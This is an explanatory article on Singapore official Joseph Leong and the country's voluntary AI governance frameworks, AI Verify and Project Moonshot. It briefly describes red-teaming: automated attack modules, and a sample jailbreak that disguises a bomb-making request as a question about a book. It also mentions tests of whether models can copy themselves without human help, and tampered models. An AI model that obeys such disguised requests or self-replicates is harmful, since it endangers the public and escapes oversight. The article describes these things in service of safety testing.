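# Joseph Leong on Singapore's practical approach to AI governance

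## Leong's office and Singapore's first AI framework, 2019 to 2022

Joseph Leong is a Singaporean civil servant who headed the staff of the country's digital ministry from April 2022 to the end of March 2026. In that time, the ministry and its agencies released voluntary guidance and testing tools for companies on artificial intelligence (AI). Leong has published little on the subject himself. The main text under his name is a January 2025 essay in ETHOS, the civil service's journal. Most of the documents that make up Singapore's approach came from agencies or from the minister, Josephine Teo. The founding document, the Model AI Governance Framework, came out in January 2019, a few weeks before Leong joined the ministry.

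### Leong's career and posts

Leong joined the Singapore Armed Forces in 1990, rose to rear-admiral, and at various times commanded the fleet and directed military intelligence, according to *Permanent Secretary Appointment* (2019) from the Public Service Division (PSD), the government office that announces senior civil service appointments. From 2014 to 2019 he was director of the Security and Intelligence Division, Singapore's foreign intelligence service.

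On 1 March 2019 Leong became Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) and second permanent secretary-designate at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), taking the full MCI post on 1 April. PSD's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022) named him to succeed Yong Ying-I as permanent secretary at MCI from 1 April 2022. He also took up two posts in the Prime Minister's Office that day, one for cybersecurity and one for Smart Nation, the government's programme for digital services. He became chairman of GovTech, the agency that builds those services, on the same date, according to the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group's *New Board Chairman Appointed to GovTech* (2022).

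On 8 July 2024 MCI became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), and his titles changed to match. PSD's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2024) called this a re-designation, and he kept his three portfolios.

He has since left all three. According to PSD's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026), Leong became Permanent Secretary (Defence) on 1 April 2026 and Chng Kai Fong took over the digital, Smart Nation and cybersecurity posts. That August, Leong visited Kuala Lumpur in his new role, on a trip that the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) described as introductory in *Permanent Secretary (Defence) Mr Joseph Leong Visits Malaysia* (2026). Anything he has said about AI since April 2026 has therefore been as a defence official.

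### What a permanent secretary does

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a Singapore ministry, and runs its staff, advises the minister and turns the minister's decisions into working programmes. The permanent secretary is unelected and answers to the minister, a politician who sits in cabinet. The leadership list in MINDEF's *Organisation* places Leong in a separate group below the minister and ministers of state, who are listed as "Political Office Holders".

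Leong shared the most senior rank at MCI for most of his time there. A ministry can have more than one permanent secretary, and Chng held a permanent secretary post for development at MCI from 2023.

By convention, an official in this position argues with the minister in private and presents the agreed line in public. Leong's speech to a defence symposium in July 2026, published as *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, is a fair example. He posed three questions about AI and cyber conflict as his own, but the commitments that followed were made on Singapore's behalf, to host a regional cyber exercise and to work with its neighbours on norms for state behaviour online. His official statements are therefore weak evidence of his private opinions, and there is even less reason to credit him with documents that his ministry's agencies wrote or speeches that Teo gave.

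### A framework without penalties

Governments can influence how companies use AI by publishing a voluntary framework, which is guidance that organisations can ignore without penalty. They can also pass hard regulation, which places legal duties on those who build or use AI and penalises breaches. One example of hard regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which fines makers and users of high-risk systems who breach their duties under it.

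Singapore began with a voluntary framework. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, circulated a discussion paper in June 2018 and developed it into the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). The government released the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, and the PDPC put it forward for consultation. In law, the PDPC is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the ministry's agency for the digital and media industries, acting under a different name. Leong inherited this approach when he started at the ministry in March, a move PSD had announced five days after the framework's release.

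The framework was not legally binding, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) noted. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), warned that companies adopting it still had to obey existing law, and that banks, hospitals and law firms might face rules of their own. The commission did offer companies one legal inducement to follow the guidance, which was that doing so would make it easier to show that they had handled data accountably, for example under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which is binding. This made the framework a little firmer than pure advice, since a company under investigation would want records showing that it had followed the guidance.

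PDPC wrote the framework for organisations that deploy AI "at scale", in any sector and with any technique, and said it was not for those merely updating off-the-shelf software. The framework covered the conduct of companies that use AI to make decisions about their customers. It excluded legal liability, intellectual property, effects on employment and the misuse of AI by "wrong people", which the commission suggested a research centre at Singapore Management University could take up. It also excluded catastrophic failure from a cyber-attack on a company that depends heavily on AI.

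### Two principles and four areas

The framework has two guiding principles. Organisations that use AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", with people's well-being and safety put first in its design and use. PDPC conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and asked organisations to strive for them. Many bodies had already published AI ethics principles, and PDPC did not aim to add new ones. S Iswaran, then the minister, wrote in the second edition's foreword that Singapore's contribution lay in turning such principles into practical steps.

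The steps fall into four areas.

- Internal governance. Someone inside the organisation should be responsible for each stage of an AI deployment, and senior management should back them. The payments company Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, scores each proposed AI project for risk. High-risk projects go to a council that includes its data, privacy and security chiefs, and low-risk ones proceed without review.
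- The level of human involvement in decisions, which an organisation settles with the help of a matrix.
- Operations management, by far the most technical area. It covers where training data came from, how biased the data may be, and whether anyone can explain or repeat the model's results.
- Communication with customers and others, which includes telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving them a way to ask for a review of a decision that affects them.

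The advice on operations is more concrete than the principles. PDPC observed that a description of an algorithm's logic may mean nothing to an ordinary person, and that a counterfactual can be more useful. For example, a bank can tell a rejected borrower that it would have approved the loan had their average debt been 15% lower. PDPC also described how the hiring-software company pymetrics checks for bias using the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. The selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group, so if 100 men and 100 women apply and the model picks 50 men, it must pick at least 40 women.

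In the second edition, PDPC told companies to find the features with the greatest effect on people and concentrate on those, rather than do all of this for every algorithm. Explainability, robustness (coping with bad or unexpected input) and regular retuning were close to essential. Having outsiders reproduce results and carrying out full audits cost more, and PDPC thought these steps might suit only particular features.

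### The human involvement matrix

PDPC distinguished three degrees of human oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: the AI recommends and a person decides. Nothing happens until that person acts.
- Human-over-the-loop: the AI runs by itself while a person supervises, adjusts it and can take control if something goes wrong.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it.

To choose a degree of oversight, an organisation rates both the likelihood and the severity of harm from a decision as high or low, which gives a grid of four boxes. PDPC worked one case through the grid and left the rest to judgement, rather than assigning a degree of oversight to every box.

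That case is an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The shop first defines the harm, which PDPC took to be a recommendation that doesn't match what the customer wants. Severity is low, because customers still choose whether to buy. Probability depends on how good the system is, but it doesn't change the result, because both remaining boxes are in the low-severity row. The shop can leave humans out of the loop, and should review that choice from time to time.

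PDPC never applied the grid to a tool that diagnoses illness, but it supplied most of what is needed to do so. The harm is a wrong or missed diagnosis, followed by the wrong treatment or none, so severity is high. A very accurate tool lowers the probability of harm, but the case stays in the high-severity row. Some of the damage may be irreversible, which the second edition lists as a further reason for caution, and a doctor is normally available with time to review the result. These factors point to human-in-the-loop, which PDPC illustrates with a doctor who uses AI to suggest possible diagnoses. Under that arrangement, the tool must give the doctor enough information to judge its suggestions, such as which factors it used and how it weighted them.

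The result depends heavily on the first step, defining harm. In the 2019 edition, PDPC added that the shop's system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and that the shop should consider adjusting it because diabetes was a growing concern. This harm is to health and builds up over many purchases. If the shop had started from that definition, "low severity" would have been much less obvious. PDPC dropped the sugary drinks from the 2020 edition and kept a general reminder to review, which is a pity because the example showed how the method can go wrong.

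Cases are harder when severity is high and no person could keep up. PDPC acknowledged in a footnote to the second edition that a human in the loop is unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in a driverless car. For safety-critical systems, it advised that a person should be able to take control or, failing that, shut the system down safely. It did not say how to weigh severity against practicality when they conflict. Most of its published company cases do not involve that conflict. The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and leaves humans out of the loop, but a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. DBS, a Singapore bank, had more at stake with its anti-money-laundering model. Computer Weekly reported that the bank considered the matrix among other things and chose human-over-the-loop.

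In all these cases the company defined the harm, estimated the odds and chose the answer. No outside body had to agree.

### What changed in 2020

The second edition appeared on 21 January 2020, again at Davos. PDPC announced in *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) that it came with a self-assessment guide, written with the World Economic Forum, and a compendium of cases from companies that had put the guidance into practice. The cases are useful illustrations but weak evidence that the framework changed behaviour, since they describe firms willing to serve as examples, and Iswaran praised the diversity of adopters in his foreword without giving a number.

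PDPC's list of changes runs to three pages. It includes a clearer account of human-over-the-loop, new material on robustness and audits, and a note that an organisation can weigh the reversibility of a harm as well as its probability and severity. The list doesn't mention that, after a year of feedback, PDPC also moved further from the language of rules. The 2019 version said organisations "should" provide general information on whether their products use AI, while the 2020 version "encouraged" them to. Organisations were also told in 2019 that they "should" include some or all of a set of governance features, which became "may wish to consider" in 2020. These changes had no legal effect because the guidance carried no penalties in either year.

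Leong was by then second permanent secretary at the ministry, serving under Yong while also holding his defence post. Iswaran signed the foreword, as he had the first. When Leong took over from Yong in April 2022, the text was more than two years old and described an even older kind of AI, a model that produces probability scores, which a company then uses to approve a loan or suggest a product. Iswaran had mentioned GPT-2, an early text generator from the American company OpenAI, as a sign of how fast the field was moving. Guidance for text generators did not come until a separate edition in 2024.

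## Testing tools and the generative AI framework, 2022 to 2024

Teo launched AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022, less than eight weeks after Leong became permanent secretary. Companies use AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, to check an AI system against a set of governance principles. IMDA and PDPC developed it, presumably doing most of the work before Leong's promotion. The launch release, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), quotes Teo and an executive of the state investor Temasek but does not name Leong.

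Until then, Singapore had asked companies to assess themselves, and customers could do little to check the results. According to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, self-assessment was a start, but companies now needed to make their claims verifiable.

### What AI Verify checks

AI Verify covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. The software runs technical tests on only three of them, according to an IMDA release carried by Microsoft as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

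- Explainability: the software estimates how much each factor contributed to the model's output.
- Robustness: it gives the model unexpected input and checks whether the model still performs as it should.
- Fairness: it compares the model's output with the correct answers, looking for bias linked to attributes that the system's owner has marked as sensitive.

IMDA built these tests from existing open-source software, such as SHAP for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness, according to *AI Verify*, a guide to the toolkit by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank.

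The other eight principles have only process checks, in which a company answers questions about how it built and runs the system and supplies documents as evidence. For accountability, it might supply a record of the managers who oversee the system. In the pilot, security, data governance and social well-being had no checks of either kind, but IMDA had added process checks for them by June 2023. The current edition, in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 106 process checks, including 17 on safety and one on explainability. It has covered generative AI since May 2025.

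At the end, the company receives a report that helps its staff interpret the technical results, with a checklist showing whether each document exists. The company runs everything on its own systems, so its model and data stay in-house. It does not receive a pass or fail. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that IMDA had left out thresholds because AI and the methods for testing it were changing quickly, and that IMDA hoped to add some later.

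This kind of checklist can't distinguish a careful risk assessment from a superficial one. The fairness test has a similar weakness, because the owner chooses the sensitive attributes. If a lender leaves nationality off the list, the software won't test for bias against foreigners.

The Ministry of Communications and Information acknowledged at the launch that AI Verify set no ethical standards and could not guarantee that a system was safe or unbiased. The minister was less careful two years later, when she said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2024) that X0PA, a Singapore recruitment software company, used the toolkit to ensure that its systems were free from bias.

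### The AI Verify Foundation

In June 2023 IMDA released AI Verify's code as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with outside help. The Foundation is a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns, according to *Singapore announces proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

Seven premier members set the toolkit's strategy and decide what to build next. They are IMDA, Temasek's AI company Aicadium, and the American companies Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. More than 50 general members joined at the start, including Meta and DBS. Abdullah (2024) reported in *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* that total membership had reached 120 a year later. Members can contribute code and testing methods.

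Six of the seven bodies steering a public testing tool sell AI products or services. Aicadium was also interested in testing as a business. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, an Aicadium vice president committed the company to developing third-party test labs.

IMDA chose this arrangement because it considered testing methods immature and needed expertise from industry and researchers. That seems right, and open code makes it hard to rig a test unnoticed. Influence over the choice of tests would be harder to spot, because the code doesn't show which tests were left out. IMDA's ownership is the main protection against such influence.

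### Why generative AI needed its own framework

The AI Verify toolkit tested models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. The AI Verify Foundation (2023) said in a primer for companies that the toolkit could not test generative AI.

IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper on generative AI on the day the Foundation launched. They listed six risks: mistakes and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), leaks of private data, disinformation and other malicious content, copyright disputes, bias, and models whose values diverge from people's. They thought the existing principles still applied but needed adapting. Many companies would build products on the same few models, so a flaw in one could spread widely, and it was unclear who should be responsible for it. People would also struggle to tell AI-generated content from real content. IMDA added that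 Singapore did not intend to pass a general AI law at the time, because regulation would need technical tools and standards that were still under development.

After a public consultation from January to March 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat announced the final framework on 30 May in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2024* (2024). *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), by the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, has nine dimensions. Six come from the discussion paper, and the other three are incident reporting, security and content provenance. The 2020 edition was mostly guidance for individual companies. The 2024 framework covers much more of what governments, model developers and whole industries might work out together.

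### Accountability along the supply chain

A chatbot often involves several companies. A developer trains the model, a cloud provider hosts it and a deployer turns it into a product. If the chatbot harms a customer, each company can blame the others.

IMDA proposed that developers and deployers divide responsibility in advance, according to how much each controls. It took the idea from cloud computing, where providers specify which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. The division would depend on the type of model, because a deployer has little control over a closed model accessed through the developer's service and more over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. IMDA said deployers who download a model should get it from a reputable platform, in case someone has tampered with it.

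IMDA said model developers should lead this work because they know their models best. But developers also have an interest in passing responsibility to their customers, which makes them an awkward choice to draft the terms. IMDA left the parties to settle the details gradually.

IMDA discussed several safety nets for harm that such agreements do not cover, without committing Singapore to any. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to underwrite some risks for their customers, such as copyright claims. Governments could update liability law to make it easier for victims to prove damage, as the European Union was then proposing. No-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame, might cover the remaining harm, though IMDA thought the idea needed more study.

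### Incident reporting

IMDA wanted AI developers to copy a practice from software security. Developers would give outside researchers a way to report safety flaws, then fix and publish each flaw within a set period, typically 90 days in software. Organisations also need internal procedures for reporting and resolving incidents. They may have to tell the public and the government too, depending on how bad the incident was and how far AI was involved.

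The difficult part of incident reporting is deciding how serious an incident must be before a company reports it, and IMDA did not set a threshold. It described the EU's AI Act as one reference point. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report a serious incident, such as a death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. IMDA also suggested an AI version of the centres through which companies share information on cyber threats. Because IMDA set no threshold and designated no recipient for reports, a company could follow this part of the framework faithfully and never report anything to an outsider, unless a law required it.

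### Safety and alignment research

Alignment means getting a model to act in line with human intentions and values. IMDA warned that existing alignment techniques did not cover every risk. It gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. IMDA wanted people's ability to control AI to keep pace with "future catastrophic risks" as well as present ones like bias.

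Some researchers aim to train better-aligned models, for instance by having AI supply some of the feedback that people now give. Others test whether trained models can do dangerous things, such as copy themselves without human help, or study the models' internal workings to find the source of bad behaviour.

IMDA directed these requests at governments and research institutes. AI companies were doing most alignment research, and IMDA wanted more public investment and more cooperation between national AI safety institutes. Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, but that money was for digital trust in general, so only part of it was for AI safety.

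### Data, security, provenance and public good

IMDA dealt with four dimensions more briefly.

- Data: developers should control the quality of their training data. Governments should explain how privacy law applies to it, and could help to build datasets for languages with little material online. On copyright, IMDA took no side and asked policymakers to keep the parties talking. Both OpenAI and the Motion Picture Association appear among the organisations it thanked for feedback.
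- Security: developers should consider security at every stage of building a system. They may also need new tools, such as filters that catch unsafe prompts and forensic methods for finding malicious code inside a model.
- Content provenance: policymakers should work with publishers and others to show people where content came from, using watermarks or tamper-resistant records of edits. IMDA conceded that users can strip this information out, and that only the company that adds a watermark can read it.
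- AI for public good: this falls mainly to governments, which should widen access to AI, use it in public services and retrain workers. Developers and equipment makers should work on saving energy.

### Testing, assurance and Project Moonshot

Under the heading of trusted development and deployment, IMDA asked developers and deployers to adopt common safety practices and tell users about them. This disclosure, which IMDA compared to a food label, would cover the model's training data, test results, safeguards, known risks and intended use, among other things, though companies could protect trade secrets. Governments would need more information about advanced models with implications for national security or society. The framework comes closest to hard regulation in suggesting that policymakers could set risk thresholds above which "additional oversight measures would apply".

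The two main ways to test a generative model are benchmarking, which scores its answers to a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. IMDA judged that both fell far short of a robust assessment.

The generative AI framework also encouraged companies to use outside testers, under its testing and assurance dimension. This would require agreed testing methods, which international standards bodies could eventually adopt, and a pool of qualified testers, perhaps with an accreditation scheme. In the near term, IMDA expected outside testers to use the same benchmarks as developers. With the same benchmarks, an outside tester can catch a misreported score but may well miss the same problems the developer missed. The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 was an attempt to match testers with companies.

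Teo launched Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for both kinds of testing, the day after Heng announced the framework. IMDA and the Foundation developed the toolkit with partners including Temasek and the AI company DataRobot.

A user connects Moonshot to a model or a finished application and chooses tests. For a benchmark, the software sends the model a set of prompts and scores its replies against the correct answers. The AI Verify Foundation calls a set of questions, with its prompt template and scoring method, a "recipe", and groups recipes into "cookbooks". The AI Verify Foundation (2024) printed a sample question in a leaflet, on whether it is true that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is no. Companies can add their own questions.

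For red teaming, a user can send hostile prompts to several applications at once and compare the replies. People can write only a limited number of these prompts, so Moonshot also includes "attack modules" that generate them automatically. The leaflet's example is a request for bomb-making instructions disguised as a question about a book. GovTech supplied a test for vulgar Singlish, the local variety of English.

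As with AI Verify, the company picks the tests and decides what score is good enough. To make results easier to compare, the Foundation agreed to develop a common safety benchmark with MLCommons, an AI testing group.

### A bank launches a chatbot

Suppose a Singapore bank builds a chatbot on a closed model from an American developer to answer customers' questions about cards and loans. Six of the nine dimensions are directly relevant to the project.

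| Dimension | What the framework recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Settle with the developer and cloud provider who handles which risks | The actual division, and any indemnity or insurance |
| Data | Check the quality of the documents and records the chatbot uses | Use of privacy tools such as anonymisation |
| Development and disclosure | Assess the risks, link the model to the bank's current fee schedule, filter prompts and replies, and publish a "food label" | How much detail to publish |
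| Testing and assurance | Consider an outside tester as well as in-house benchmarks and red teaming | Which tests to run, what score is enough and whether to hire the tester |
| Security | Screen messages for attempts to manipulate the chatbot | The choice of tools |
| Incident reporting | Create a channel for reporting flaws and a procedure for fixing them | Which failures to report outside the bank, and to whom |

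The whole middle column is voluntary too, except where existing law applies, as the Personal Data Protection Act does to customers' records.

Suppose the chatbot quotes the wrong early-repayment fee to several hundred borrowers. If the fee schedule was out of date, the bank is responsible, because it controlled that document. If the schedule was correct and the model misread it, responsibility is less clear. The bank chose the model and could have tested it on such questions, but only the developer could retrain it. A developer's promise to cover copyright claims would not apply. The bank would also decide for itself whether the mistake was serious enough to report.

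In practice a bank has less freedom, because it also answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. In 2024 MAS already had principles for the responsible use of AI in finance. It has since issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that a bank is accountable for the AI in its services even when another company built or runs it. The bank would therefore be accountable to MAS for the misread fee schedule. The guidelines start to apply in October 2027, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle to October 2028.

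### The case that trust helps innovation

Officials presented these measures as helping innovation. Heng said that the right guardrails create the conditions to innovate safely, and Teo said the next day that "good governance enables sustained innovation". The fullest written version of this argument is ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), an unsigned article published in the same month as Leong's essay. It argues that people and businesses will use AI if they have confidence in it, and that companies can innovate responsibly when they know what the government expects. It adds that a law passed too early might be impractical or impossible to enforce.

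Teo also argued that existing laws dealt with many harms. The government can order a correction to fake news whether or not AI wrote it, and threatening to share an intimate image is a crime even if the image is a deepfake.

The best evidence that trust matters is Teo's passing remark in the same speech that many employers in Singapore did not yet plan to use AI in recruitment, mostly because they worried about biased outcomes. A fairness test they trusted could well change their minds, but it is less clear that a voluntary test run by the company selling the software would be enough.

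Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, compared the approach to Singapore's high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance. Those sectors have binding rules and regulators who can enforce them, so the comparison supports hard regulation at least as well as it supports voluntary guidance. Teo acknowledged that AI differs because the science of AI safety is still young. In 2024 she had likened AI to the first mass-market cars, which people drove before anyone knew all the risks or how to reduce them, and argued that research would give future laws a firmer basis. The young state of the science is a good reason for leaving pass marks out of AI Verify, but a weaker one for leaving incident reporting voluntary, since lawmakers would need reports of failures as part of their evidence.

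## Leong's own argument: the January 2025 essay and other statements

Leong wrote his essay, ETHOS's *AI in the Public Service* (2025), for fellow public officers, whereas IMDA wrote its frameworks for companies. Most of the essay is about getting public officers to use AI, and only a few paragraphs near the end cover rules for AI in the wider economy. *Governing AI*, the article quoted above from the same issue, gives a full account of Singapore's governance approach. ETHOS's contents page credits it to Lee Wan Sie and Nur Syahidah Sahrom, so its arguments are not Leong's.

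Leong begins by explaining why the government changed its plans. Its first National AI Strategy, in 2019, concentrated on research, talent and specialised uses in a few sectors. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, then made AI useful to people without specialist knowledge, and the government responded with a second strategy in December 2023. Leong hopes for breakthroughs in fields such as cancer research and climate change, but he also wants ordinary officers to use AI in their daily work. He expects larger gains from changing how agencies operate than from doing the same work faster. He adds that simpler computing methods are sometimes enough, and that agencies should start from a problem rather than the technology.

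### Three levels of risk

Leong accepts that AI poses a real risk to privacy and security because it depends on large amounts of data. Some people worry that this risk is too great for government work. In response, he would sort uses by risk and vary the rules accordingly.

- Lower risk: Leong puts most government tasks here. Officers still have to protect data, take basic cybersecurity measures and plan for a service going down, but they face lighter IT rules.
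- Higher risk: critical services need a more conservative approach and stronger safeguards. Leong does not rule out AI for them. He thinks officers who handle sensitive information should have powerful tools too, configured differently.
- The "grey category" in between: the leaders of each agency must use their judgement, because "no one else can own the risk calculations".

The government had already acted on the first of these. It had just reviewed Instruction Manual 8 (IM8), its internal rules on IT, to cut the compliance work for lower-risk applications. It also planned to separate its networks, so that officers could use online tools in one environment and handle sensitive material in another. Leong expected that to happen over the next one to two years.

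These levels are for the government's own systems, and Leong does not propose them for private companies, so they are quite different from the legal risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

Leong gives no figures to show that most tasks are low risk. The claim is plausible, since much of public officers' work involves words, as he points out, and an officer can check a draft before sending it. But the share of low-risk tasks is a poor guide to where serious harm would come from. A ministry could have a thousand harmless uses of AI and one that wrongly stops people's benefit payments.

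### Three government tasks

Leong names several tools and services in the essay but doesn't assign them to levels. The placements below are an attempt to apply his reasoning.

An officer might use SmartCompose, an AI writing assistant for correspondence with the public, to answer a question about a library's opening hours. This is a low-risk task because the reply contains nothing confidential, the officer reads it before it goes out, and a mistake is easy to correct. In the Civil Service College's *Putting Our Feet to The Fire*, He Ruimin and Andrea Phua, two officials leading Singapore's AI work, describe simple rules that suit such tasks: officers should not compromise security, and whoever submits a piece of work is responsible for it.

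A chatbot is harder to place. Agencies can build their own on the AIBots platform. Suppose a housing agency builds one to answer residents' questions about a grant. If the chatbot only points people to the published rules, it is little riskier than a search page. If it wrongly tells a family that they don't qualify, they may give up on money they were entitled to, and no officer would know. The chatbot therefore belongs in the grey category, and the head of the agency has to decide how to handle it. They could restrict it to quoting the rules or have an officer confirm every refusal. Leong offers no test for choosing between these options. PDPC's human involvement matrix would help, but he doesn't mention it.

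Leong says AI and automation have already transformed border clearance, among other areas. An automated gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport can reject a genuine traveller, which causes a delay, or admit someone using another person's passport, which is a security failure. An outage could stop a whole checkpoint. Border clearance is surely a critical service, and Leong asks for "more robust, risk-appropriate measures" in such cases but doesn't list any. Sensible ones would include regular tests for both kinds of error and enough staffed counters to keep people moving when the gates fail.

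Leong's levels have a weakness that none of these cases shows. He does not separate how sensitive the data is from how much damage a wrong answer would do. He lists translation among the general tasks that AI tools can help with. A leaflet about medicine doses contains no secrets, so an agency that thought mainly about data security would put translating it at the lowest level, and an officer could use an ordinary online tool. If the translation gives the wrong dose and nobody who reads the language checks it, patients could be harmed.

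### Competence, and learning by failing

Leong leaves the grey cases to agency heads, so a lot depends on their judgment. He treats a lack of competence as a risk in itself. Officers who doubt their own ability tend to avoid risk and so may pass up useful tools, while those who can't assess risk properly may make bad trade-offs. Training ought to address both problems, so it should lead officers to refuse some uses of AI for good reasons as well as to use it more.

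Most of the support Leong describes is meant to get officers to use AI more. They meet at "AI Wednesdays" to share what they have tried, and he hopes those who see their peers succeed will think they can do it too. He also wants officers to know whom to call for computing resources, technical expertise or an explanation of the rules. This support would help an agency that is too timid about AI, but it is less clear that it would help one that is too confident. Leong mentions no outside check on an agency head's decision.

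Leong acknowledges that the government doesn't know in advance what will work. He writes that "there is no ready playbook" and that leading governments are learning by doing. He says officers should start small, accept failures, learn from them and try again, though he admits that most are not used to working this way.

This seems right for tasks where failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A poor draft from SmartCompose wastes a few minutes. Most families misled by the grant chatbot would not know that anything had gone wrong, so the agency could repeat the mistake for months while believing the trial was a success. Agencies can learn from failures only if someone looks for them and records them. Leong wants agencies to share their experiments and use cases, but he doesn't describe a system for reporting what went wrong.

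Leong's subject in this passage is the working culture of the public service. He may well believe that rules for companies should be voluntary because a government still learning should not legislate, but he does not argue that here.

### Market failure and the need for assurance

Leong also gives reasons for the government to look beyond its own use of AI. He argues that some large problems, left to commercial interests alone, "could result in market failure". His examples are transport, energy use, healthcare and help for disadvantaged people. A market fails when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but produce a poor result for society. Leong doesn't explain how this would happen with AI. One plausible case is a diagnostic tool that would greatly benefit society, but that no company could charge enough for to cover its costs because the patients are few or poor. He wants governments to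 bring in the right expertise and make sure that the solutions serve the public, while leaving some problems to businesses and working with them on many others.

That is an argument for public money and effort, and it has little bearing on how strictly to regulate. His point about assurance is more relevant to regulation. He writes that when the government applies AI, it needs to assure people that the technology is subject to good governance frameworks and good testing, and that it complies "where needed" with regulations that protect them from its worst effects.

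Leong did not oppose regulation, and saw frameworks, testing and law as things to use together. He writes that the government was studying how to manage deepfakes, with "appropriate legislation and regulation" as well as technical tools. This was a safe thing for an official to say, as Singapore had passed a law against election deepfakes three months earlier.

The phrase "where needed" could cover a great deal or almost nothing. His only example is deepfakes, a relatively easy case because the harm is obvious and few people would defend the conduct. He doesn't say whether the same reasoning would justify legal duties for a company whose hiring software is biased, or for a developer that releases a model without adequate testing.

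### The small-state argument

Leong's most distinctive argument is about how much a small country's laws can achieve. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies largely build AI outside Singapore, and deploy it from there.
2. For that reason, "there is only so much our domestic laws can do".
3. Singapore should therefore take part in international work on AI rules and norms, as early and as substantially as possible.
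4. Within Singapore, many specific uses need oversight from the agencies that know the sector. Each of those agencies has foreign counterparts and international bodies that it can work with.
5. Governing AI is therefore a job for the whole government, at home and abroad. The centre supplies frameworks, best practices and common tools, such as those for testing systems or detecting bias.

The first two steps are fairly convincing for model development. An American company decides in the United States what data to train on and which safety tests to run. Singapore could forbid the sale of models that fail its own tests, but it has limited bargaining power. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there, and it has about 450 million residents to Singapore's six million. A developer that disliked Singapore's demands could leave, and Singapore would probably lose more than the developer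 would.

Leong doesn't say why it matters to join international work early. Presumably a small state has the most influence while the rules are still in draft, before the large powers have settled them. This strategy depends on other governments agreeing on something useful, and Singapore's effort will be wasted if they produce only vague norms that constrain nobody.

The argument is much weaker when applied to how people use AI. A hospital or employer in Singapore is subject to Singapore law no matter who built its software. The government could require the hospital to test a foreign diagnostic tool before relying on it, or require the employer to tell applicants that software had rejected them. MAS has since done something similar for banks with its guidelines on AI risk. Singapore's reliance on foreign AI is therefore a weak reason to prefer voluntary frameworks to hard regulation at home.

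Leong doesn't claim that it is. He assigns domestic uses of AI to the sector agencies, some of which can make and enforce binding rules. This is a reason to doubt that one general AI law would work well, but it allows for plenty of other law.

Relying on sector agencies is a problem when products don't belong to a single sector, as some don't. A general chatbot can give the same person medical, legal and financial advice, and it isn't obvious which agency should take the lead. Leong mentions a Whole of Government AI Governance Roundtable that meets regularly, where agencies share developments and find expertise. Agencies might settle such questions there, but he describes it as a place for collaboration and doesn't mention a power to assign responsibility.

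### The 2023 Singapore Conference on AI

Leong presents the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023, as a response to the need for assurance. He writes that the government wanted to bring together experts from around the world who shared its conviction that AI should serve the public good. Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, told the delegates that conferences on AI were "a dime a dozen" and asked what Singapore's could add.

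The conference produced 12 questions, which the Ministry of Communications and Information lists in full in *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). The ministry and the Smart Nation Group ran the conference with the Topos Institute, a research organisation. The 42 delegates, from academia, industry and government, also outlined ways to track progress on each question. Several questions concern the benefits of AI, for example in education and scientific research. Others are about how to choose and implement the values that AI systems should follow, how to evaluate AI safety, and how to mitigate both catastrophic risks and harms that are already happening. The delegates acknowledged that opinions differed on how severe and likely these risks were.

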